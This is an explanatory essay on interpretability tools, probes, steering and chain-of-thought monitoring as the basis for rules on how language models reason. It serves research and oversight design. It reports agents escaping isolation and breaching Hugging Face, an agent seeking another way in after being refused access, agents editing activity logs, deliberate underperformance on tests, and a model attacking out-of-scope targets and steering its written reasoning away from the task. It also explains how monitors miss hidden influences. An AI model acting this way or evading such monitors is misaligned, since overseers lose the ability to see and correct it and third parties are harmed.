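# What interpretability tools must be able to do before rules can govern how a language model reasons

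## What it means to set rules for a model's reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it one token at a time. Companies increasingly run such models as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing and running code, browsing the internet and calling other software. A rule, meaning a requirement that a law, a regulator or a company sets, can apply to the model's output, such as a message, a file or a command. It can also apply to the model's intermediate reasoning, which is everything the model computes between its input and its final answer or action, whether or not any of it appears as text.

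Setting rules for a language model's reasoning requires special tools because nobody wrote the steps inside the model, so an engineer cannot read them line by line as in a conventional program. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability research tries to recover those mechanisms. Its goals, on their account, include monitoring a model for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying its internal mechanisms and predicting its behaviour in new situations. They judged that the field still needed considerable progress on most of its goals.

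### From tokens to activations

The software around a model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer performs two operations. Attention lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it: the layer scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the earlier tokens' contributions in those proportions. A feedforward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both operations add their results to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, as Naseem (2026) explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. Leaving out some scaling steps, the vector for token *i* after layer *ℓ* is

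$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feedforward output}.$$

This vector is an activation. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives its usual length as 3,000 to 8,000 numbers for models with seven or eight billion parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

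A model's activations are numbers with no labels to show what they represent. In a three-neuron example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a researcher runs many texts about cats through the model and averages the activations to get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The arrow from [0, 0, 0] to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and a later activation close to it is evidence that the model is processing something about cats. A feature is a direction or pattern that appears to represent one concept. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from activations in roughly this way. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding or subtracting the cat direction, to change what the model does. Probes and steering are white-box methods because they use the model's activations or weights as well as its text.

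Many models also write text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. While the model computes one token, information moves only upward, from early layers to late ones. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier tokens, but a result from a late layer can get back into an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the written text, which works as a kind of scratch memory.

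Hard tasks therefore leave written reasoning to read. That text may not be faithful, meaning it may not closely match the computation that produced the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies decisions that a model encodes before its visible reasoning begins. Latent reasoning is reasoning that stays in the model's vectors and doesn't become text. Some researchers now deliberately build models to do multi-step inference this way, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) examines this work.

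### Rules on outputs and rules on reasoning

A company can enforce a rule on outputs, such as "Do not send this message", without knowing anything about the model, by comparing each outgoing message with a description of the forbidden ones. A rule on reasoning, such as "Stop when the model represents the next action as unauthorised", depends on a state inside the model, and an inspector who sees only the action cannot tell whether that state occurred.

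One argument for taking on this extra difficulty is that words are easy to disguise. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that a user can paraphrase or obscure a harmful request until a text filter misses it, while the model still processes the concept internally. Another argument is that identical actions can serve different ends. A command that copies a folder, for example, looks the same in a backup and in a theft. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express (*When AI agents slip the leash*) that current monitoring is likely to miss an agent using an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended.

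One of Arora's own examples shows the limits of these arguments. An OpenAI agent assigned to summarise public data on medical spending was refused access by an Australian government website and then tried another way in. Arora thinks the monitoring system should have treated that sequence as a red flag. A log of the agent's actions would have been enough to detect it. Rules on reasoning are justified when actions alone don't show whether something is wrong, or when a response after the action would come too late.

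Such rules generally take the form "if a tool reads condition C at step t, then response R follows". The step can be a single token, a sentence of the chain of thought, or the moment before the agent calls a piece of software. GAVEL follows this form closely. It uses a classifier trained to recognise "cognitive elements", such as "making a threat" or "payment processing", in the activations behind each token. The system lists the elements that have appeared in a window of recent tokens, typically the whole conversation. A rule pairs a logical formula over that list with an action. One example tells the system to refuse if the model is creating content and the content directs someone to click, grant access or hand over personal information. The system evaluates the formula at each token, and if it is true, the system can stop the model, replace the output with a scripted reply, or steer the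 activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated the detection and left the responses to earlier work. Making a threat is also more concrete than exceeding one's authority, so good results in detecting threats would not show that a tool can detect a model exceeding its authority.

The condition can also refer to written reasoning. In *interwhen* (2026), an extractor, usually a prompted language model, pulls facts out of a partial reasoning trace, such as the name and arguments of a tool call or a partial answer. A small program then checks those facts against each written rule and returns true, false or a third value, U, presumably for traces that do not yet show whether the rule is met. Rules of this form need not concern misconduct either. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a monitor on internal states that detects high uncertainty in a reasoning step and makes the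 model regenerate the step.

### Four responses and what they demand

The lightest response is to record the reading in a log. A false alarm then does little harm, because the agent keeps working and someone can sort the entries later.

An alert takes up a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer, a person or another model, can still reject a wrong reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for its own models that begins with activation probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that meant some false alarms. Flagged activity goes to a reviewing model, along with a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, so that the reviewer can also catch some of the cases the probes missed.

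A halt takes effect before anyone reviews the case, so a false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A reading that arrives after the action is useless. Halting does not require control over the model's internals, because ordinary software outside the model can withhold the next tool call. GAVEL's scripted reply amounts to a halt followed by a substitute for what was stopped. The same is true of the survey's return to an earlier step and of replacing a flagged action with a safer one, which Korbak and colleagues mention.

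Steering, which lets the model continue with altered activations, demands the most because someone has to know which change produces the wanted effect and what else it will disturb. A good probe does not supply this knowledge. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on steering mathematical reasoning, notes that being able to decode a property from activations is not enough to steer effectively. Naseem gives a reason: a probe can pick up information that the model's later computations never use. Steering can also work without a representation of reasoning to target. The COMPASS method has none, yet steering the parts of the model it selected raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems, by 16 points on average. Reading and changing are separate abilities, though they sometimes coincide. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, directions that probes had identified also served to improve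 the model's reasoning.

Three terms cover these demands. A property of a model's reasoning is observable when a tool can read it with a known error rate. It is steerable when a tool can change it on purpose, with a known success rate and known side effects. It is verifiable when people, including at least one party that does not trust the developer, can test the claims about the reading and the change.

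"Observable" is narrower than "monitorable". The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. An agent could be highly monitorable even if no tool can read a particular property of its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one model reviewing another's actions and reasoning text, so typical monitors today do not look at activations.

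Good results are easy to mistake for verifiable ones. OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, with its current monitors running. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. The newspaper adds that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. The result may well be right, but outsiders cannot yet check it.

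The closest published division is in Ansari (2026). *Beyond Training* sorts mechanisms for governing deployed models into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which match the definitions above only loosely. Enforcement is much broader than steering because it includes controls on the platform around the model. The paper also places the monitorability of the chain of thought under verification, while the definitions above place it under observation.

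| Response | Observable? | Steerable? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Yes, though later sorting can remove errors | No | Only if outsiders rely on the log |
| Alert a reviewer | Yes, with few missed cases | No | Only if outsiders rely on the alerts |
| Halt | Yes, before the action and with few false alarms | No | Yes, if the halt is to count as a safeguard for others |
| Steer | Yes, both before and after the change | Yes | Yes, for the reading and for the change |

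A company that sets a rule for itself may accept its own tests in the last column, but a regulator that writes the same rule into law needs outside verification for every row, including the first.

### A coding agent with a written scope

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software. The agent's written instructions list the systems it is authorized to use: the billing code, a test server and a store of approved software packages. Everything else is out of scope. The company adds a rule that the agent must pause and wait for a person when its reasoning represents the next action as out of scope. In the general form, C is that representation, t is the moment before each tool call, and R is the pause.

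The agent has to repair a failing test. The cause is in the live customer database, which is not on the list, and the agent has found a password for it in a configuration file. It writes a script that logs in to the database, and its next tool call runs that script on the test server. The rule on reasoning is meant for this case, because a simple filter that compares the call with the list allows it when the call names only the test server.

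The rule can work only if the scope settles such cases in advance. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora told The Indian Express, and he expects many organisations to check agents against an unwritten sense of good behaviour. A probe could not determine whether a script on the test server may reach other machines if the list left that unclear.

For the rule to catch a breach, the model must also represent the action as out of scope. If it has misread the list or lost track of it, there is no such state to detect, and the script runs. The company therefore still needs its filter to catch some of the breaches that the rule misses.

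The probe must then distinguish this state from similar ones. The concept of being out of scope will also be active when the model reads its instructions, or when it considers using the database and rejects the idea. If the agent paused every time this happened, it would be useless. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a probe is only as good as the range of contexts used to build it, and one concept may have several directions.

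An interpretability tool has to read the model before the tool call, on the system that serves the model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, describes classifiers that read openly available models just before a tool call and estimate whether the tool is necessary and how risky it is. They drew partly on signals for passwords and account access, which would presumably also be active during a permitted login. Reading a model while serving it is difficult because earlier tools assumed a single device or offline analysis, while large models run split across several processors, according to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026). The paper's own system reads and steers models of up to 70 billion parameters during normal operation. The closest real counterpart to this example is OpenAI's internal coding traffic,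 which skips the activation probes and goes directly to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit.

For the pause to hold, the software enforcing it must run where the agent cannot alter it. Arora lists agents editing their own activity logs among the things monitoring tends to miss. If the company wanted to steer the agent away from the database instead of pausing it, it would also need to know that steering had not impaired the agent's programming ability.

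Finally, anyone outside the company who relies on the rule would need evidence that the probe measures what the company claims and that it was switched on. Outsiders cannot assume it was on. The Hugging Face incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active, according to Diario TI's account of OpenAI's publication.

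## Whether the written chain of thought is enough

The billing company could try to enforce its rule without a probe. Before each tool call, a second language model would read the agent's chain of thought, and the agent would pause if the text treated the next action as out of scope. The company would need no access to weights or activations, and an employee could later read the same text and judge whether the second model had been right. If this worked well enough, rules on reasoning would hardly need interpretability tools.

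### The case for reading the text

Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, proposed monitoring the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They granted that this would miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does. They also argued that long enough reasoning has to pass through the written text, which gives the proposal a firmer basis than the hope that models will be candid.

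Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how much a monitor gains from the text. In their tests a model performs a task and a second model answers a question about it, for instance whether a hint influenced the answer. Their score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}.$$

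*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports that frontier models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall on a measure that multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that the chain of thought also helped a weak monitor check a strong agent, which matters to a regulator whose own models are less capable than the one it is checking.

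The written chain of thought is most useful where actions are ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test. From its actions alone, it looks like a model that can't do any better. Highly destructive actions are usually obvious without the chain of thought. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what happened in the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, 2026).

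Some evidence bears on the property that the billing company cares about. AISI ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity tests in which out-of-scope targets on the internet appeared to be reachable. OpenAI reports that in a subset of runs that were more likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered the scope of its task in its chain of thought every time, and often attacked the targets anyway. A reviewer of those runs would have seen scope discussed, but would still have had to tell a passing mention from a judgement that the next action was out of scope.

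A chain of thought can leave out a good deal and still help someone stop a bad action, because monitorability, as AISI defines it, draws on all the available evidence. An omission matters to a rule when the rule is about what was left out.

Even supporters of monitoring a model's written chain of thought call the method fragile. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end this way of observing a model's reasoning, and that some training methods proposed for safety may also make the text less informative.

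### Decisions that come before the text

*Therefore I am. I Think* examines a choice that agents make constantly, whether to call a software tool. The researchers took two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two collections of requests, some of which the available tools could satisfy and some of which they could not. They recorded each model's activations just before the first token of the chain of thought. On these they trained a probe that turns an activation **x** into a probability of a tool call, using a list of learned weights **w**:

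$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}}.$$

They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Its prediction before the reasoning began matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly.

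A high score of this kind could come from something less interesting than a decision. Some requests may come with no tools at all, and a probe that merely registered whether a suitable tool was on offer would predict many of the choices. The researchers therefore also steered the models. They averaged the activations in tool-call cases, subtracted the average in the other cases, and added the difference **v** to the activations with a strength *α*:

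$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

A negative *α* discourages tool calls. At the strongest setting, with written reasoning switched on, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the requests and whether steering encouraged or discouraged tool calls. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

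The text that accompanied the reversed choices is worrying because a reviewer who read only that text would find a false explanation for the tool call. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models then compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into categories. On one collection, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool. They judged that the reasoning rested mainly on invented facts, default values or user wishes in 53 of these, and that it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it in the other 5.

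Steering in the other direction left more visible traces. When it stopped Qwen3-4B from calling a tool on the same collection, the judges most often saw extra hedging, in 18 of the 27 cases where they agreed.

These results show that a model can write a fluent justification for a choice that something else produced, but not how often this happens in normal use. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering shaped the text as well as the choice. Deciding whether to call one tool also takes little reasoning, so the structural argument of Korbak and colleagues doesn't cover it. But the billing company's rule applies at precisely that point, the tool call.

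### Influences that the text leaves out

Researchers knew by 2023 that a model's written chain of thought can omit factors that influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as the order of the answer choices, could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues found that how faithfully the chain of thought reflected the model's reasoning varied by task and often declined as models became more capable. Both studies predate models that reason at length before they answer.

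Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran a newer version of this test on seven such models. They gave a model a task, noted its answer, and ran the task again with an irrelevant detail added, such as a remark that one airline had faced criticism for its labour practices. Whenever the detail changed the answer, they used a monitor built on GPT-5 to judge from the chain of thought whether the detail had played a part. In one version of the prompt the detail came up in passing, and in the other the user told the model to act on it and hide that it had. The monitor had an easier job than a real one would, because the researchers told it which detail to look for.

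The table gives the share of changed answers in which the monitor detected the influence. For ratings, it gives the share of details with a statistically significant effect. In the multiple-choice task, the "detail" was a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers.

| Task | Instructed to act on the detail and conceal it | Detail in passing | Detail in passing, plus a developer's instruction to focus on what matters |
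|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% on average for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Models instructed to conceal something tended to mention the instructions, which made them easier to catch than models without such instructions. Most published tests of chain-of-thought monitoring rely on instructions or incentives of this kind, so they probably overstate how well monitoring works. On the g-mean² scale, the versions with a passing detail scored 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81, in the order of the table, compared with the 0.7 to 0.8 that Guan and colleagues found across their broader set of tests.

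The last column should worry well-meaning companies, because its instructions resemble those a careful developer might add to reduce bias. In the everyday choices, these instructions barely changed how often the detail swayed the answer, but they removed most of the evidence from the text. In the hiring tasks, detection fell from 46% to 9%. A rule that forbids a hiring tool from weighing irrelevant personal details therefore can't rely on the tool's written reasoning. A better check is to change the detail and see whether the rating moves, which is how the researchers established the bias.

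A direct test partly supported the structural argument. The researchers broke the detail into a series of linked facts, which the model had to find and connect before the detail could influence its answer. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. Six links were enough to force most models to write out the reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15. More capable models can apparently do more reasoning between one written token and the next, where a monitor can't see it.

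Some of the silence may instead be due to Anthropic's interface, which returned only summaries of the reasoning for the three Claude models in the study, so the monitor could not read what they had written. Outsiders often face such limits. Apollo Research evaluated Astra before its release. According to OpenAI, Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 to compare how often the models mentioned being tested.

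### Correcting the reasoning by editing it

A readable chain of thought also seems to offer a simple form of control. If a doctor corrects one item on a diagnostic checklist that a model has filled in, the diagnosis should change to match. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models with four kinds of written structure: grading rubrics, answers to fact-checking questions, database queries and step-by-step records of a running program.

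They chose tasks in which a fixed function *C* gives the correct decision for any version of the structure. Suppose that the model writes the structure *m* and the decision *y*. The researchers replace *m* with an edited version *m\**, leave the original question in place, and obtain a new decision *y\**. They then compare two rates:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \text{share of cases with } C(m)=y,$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \text{share of cases with } C(m)=y \text{ and } C(m^*)=y^*.$$

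The first rate measures how often a model's decision agrees with its own written steps. The second measures how often the decision also changes to match when the steps change. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was lower by about 20 percentage points on average. The gap was widest for the largest model, Qwen3-235B. When it predicted the output of short programs, its answer agreed with its written steps in 74% of cases, but it passed both tests in only 16%. It presumably didn't need the written steps because it could work out the output from the program itself. In chemistry grading, where the score is a weighted sum of the rubric items, the gap for the strongest models was smaller, at 6 to 13 points.

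The linked facts showed the same pattern. Written steps control the answer to the extent that the model needs them, and a capable model can often reach the answer without them.

The evidence is limited as a test of reasoning models, because the researchers switched off the Qwen 3 models' built-in reasoning mode and a rubric is much more structured than a free chain of thought. Some of the failures may also be arithmetic errors, since the model had to compute *C* itself. When the researchers gave that computation to an external tool, most of the gap disappeared. This suggests that a practical rule could have the model write down the facts, people correct them, and ordinary software draw the conclusion. An edit would then take effect even if the model would have ignored it.

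### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought can be relied on for monitoring only as long as the model has little control over what it writes there. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities built a test of this control, CoT-Control, from more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the form of the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction. A model that can't follow such simple instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either, so low scores are reassuring. In March 2026 the scores of 13 models ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

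Astra, by contrast, complied in 60.9% of cases where the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The increase held across three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In one example, Astra was asked which official had a particular nickname and told to think about anything else. It described a sunlit desk in its chain of thought and then gave the right answer.

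The figures measure what Astra can do when asked, and OpenAI treats them as an early warning. The company stresses that its most troubling findings come from tests that push Astra to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. It also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task depends on inside unrelated text. If Astra cannot do this, the danger is confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* considers the claim that Astra lacks this ability unjustified. That caution is reasonable, because failing to find an ability in tests is weaker evidence than demonstrating one.

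Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody encouraged it to hide anything. On the tests developed by Guan and colleagues, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the chains were long, although Astra's text remained less informative in two kinds of task. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but not by enough to make up the difference, so monitors given everything still did worse on Astra overall.

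When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, the model could still complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. AISI's evaluations suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Korbak and colleagues can still be right in their structural argument that long enough reasoning must pass through the text. But it is unclear how long the reasoning must be, and the threshold appears to be rising. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) had examined such routes to weaker oversight for AISI a few months earlier.

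OpenAI's monitoring system for Astra reads the model's actions and their results as well as its chain of thought. In one sabotage test, a monitor that saw all three missed almost nothing. The researchers had tuned it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so it would suit logging or alerts better than automatic halts. OpenAI's production system, which must also rate how urgent each case is, sometimes failed to give sabotage the highest priority.

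### Reasoning that never becomes text

The looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth, is one design for latent reasoning. A token's vector passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. If *B* is the block and **h**<sub>r</sub> the vector after *r* passes, then

$$\mathbf{h}_{r+1} = B(\mathbf{h}_r), \qquad r = 0, 1, \ldots, R-1.$$

Running a block of 10 layers 4 times gives as many successive steps as 40 layers but requires storing the weights of only 10. Looped models are attractive because they can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to studies that Kahn mentions.

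The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but neither gave specifics nor denied the use of the technique. *What Is a Looped Transformer?* quotes him as saying that Astra and the company's other leading models have a depth of computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That limit covers only depth, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. The claim that Astra uses looping is still a press report that OpenAI has not publicly denied.

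A looped transformer can still write a chain of thought. Some of the alarm rested on the mistaken belief that it can't. Kahn, for example, writes that such a model produces only a final answer, with no chain of thought in natural language. But OpenAI's system card prints several examples of Astra's chain of thought. Raschka explains in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the visible text. It adds computation before each token, as ordinary extra layers would, and the model may then need fewer written steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that looping is also limited, since the hidden state does not build up without bound over a whole task and extra passes over the same token presumably stop helping at some point.

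A limit on depth would not be enough to keep reasoning readable, though. If Pachocki's figure is correct, Astra is at most twice as deep as a model from 2023, yet the tasks it can complete without written reasoning have apparently grown by far more than that, even compared with much more recent models. Better use of the same number of layers would have this effect. OpenAI also says it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Banning looping might slow the trend, and might stop other companies from going further, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worries they will. But the regulator would still have to measure monitorability in each new model.

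*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* shows that interpretability tools such as probes can recover some information from latent reasoning. These tools don't replace a written chain of thought, though, because a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, while a reader can notice a plan that nobody had thought to look for. In a looped model, a probe trained on the vector after one pass also may not work after the next, so its builders would have to test it at each pass.

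OpenAI now presents monitoring activations as a possible supplement to reading the chain of thought. Pachocki told reporters at Astra's launch that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring and named activation monitoring as one option, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In late October, OpenAI described the layered system that begins with activation probes, NDTV Profit reported.

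## Reading concepts from a model's activations

A company that uses probes as the first stage of its monitoring, as OpenAI says it does, needs to know how often they are wrong and on which inputs. Published results range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, sometimes for the same probe. Much of the difference comes from which cases researchers test and the threshold at which the probe raises an alert.

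### From labelled examples to an alert

To build a probe for its rule, the billing company would collect many moments at which its coding agent was about to call a tool. It would label each one 1 if the agent represented the action as out of scope and 0 if it did not. It would then run the model over these cases and save the activation **h** that one layer, often near the middle, produces at the last token before the call. As with the tool-call probe described earlier, a training program searches for weights **w**, here with an added number *b*, that make the score

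$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. Each case adds a penalty, −ln *p* if its label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) if its label is 0, so confident mistakes cost the most. The language model itself doesn't change.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and training produced **w** = (2, −1, 3) and *b* = −1. Just before the agent runs the script that logs in to the customer database, the activation is (0.6, 0.2, 0.5). The sum is 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* is about 0.82. Before an ordinary edit to the billing code, the activation is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the sum is −1.1, and *p* is about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.7, the software pauses the agent in the first case and lets it continue in the second.

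The score of 0.82 is not an 82% chance that the action is out of scope. If half of the training cases were out of scope but only one in ten thousand real calls is, the true chance will be far lower.

The calculation is the same for a real activation and takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed **h**. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

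### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Once the company has fixed a threshold, two rates describe the probe's errors:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{positive cases flagged}}{\text{all positive cases}}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{negative cases flagged}}{\text{all negative cases}}.$$

Lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate and the false alarm rate but never lower them. AUROC, the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four negative cases score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive case has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 0.75 catches two of the three positive cases with no false alarms. Catching the third requires lowering the threshold to just below 0.4, which also flags one of the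 four negative cases.

A probe can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the strict thresholds that an automatic halt would need. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. It found 56.8% of the runs with falsification when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%.

In the same experiment, the agents were Gemini models, but the researchers replayed the records of their runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and read that model's activations. The probe therefore measured how GLM processed the records. This may be useful for monitoring, but it does not show what Gemini represented during the runs.

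### What the probe may have learned instead

A probe can do well on new test cases without reading the intended concept. It may have enough capacity to memorise an answer for each kind of input, in which case the result says more about the probe than about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might have label 7 in every sentence. Since grammar doesn't predict these labels, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

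$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech and could memorise most of the control labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed which layer looked more informative. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

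Other researchers agreed that a control was needed but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best possible model for the control task just memorises each word's label, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the activations contain the answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, because a probe that has to memorise the labels produces a longer code.

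Neither method deals with the problem that should worry the billing company most, which is that a probe can learn to detect something that merely accompanies the target property in the training data. If every out-of-scope case in the training set involved a password, the probe could learn to detect passwords. It would score well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. In use, it would stop permitted logins and miss out-of-scope actions that needed no password. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

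A control can test for a suspected shortcut of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predicted whether transplanting an activation from a chain of thought would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position, which left position as the only information the controls could use. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

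The billing company could do the same with passwords, shuffling the labels separately among cases with a password and cases without one. A probe that beats this control has learned something besides whether a password is present. It may still depend on an unsuspected correlate, and the control doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads.

### Probes at Google and Anthropic

Testing a probe on new kinds of input is the most direct way to find such shortcuts, and companies that run probes on real traffic have had to do this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed.

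A probe scores the activation at each token, so it needs a way to combine those scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest way is to average them. That works for a short prompt, but in an input of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about one nine-thousandth of the average. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short inputs, then tested them on requests buried in long collections of code. They also tested the probes on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to avoid detection.

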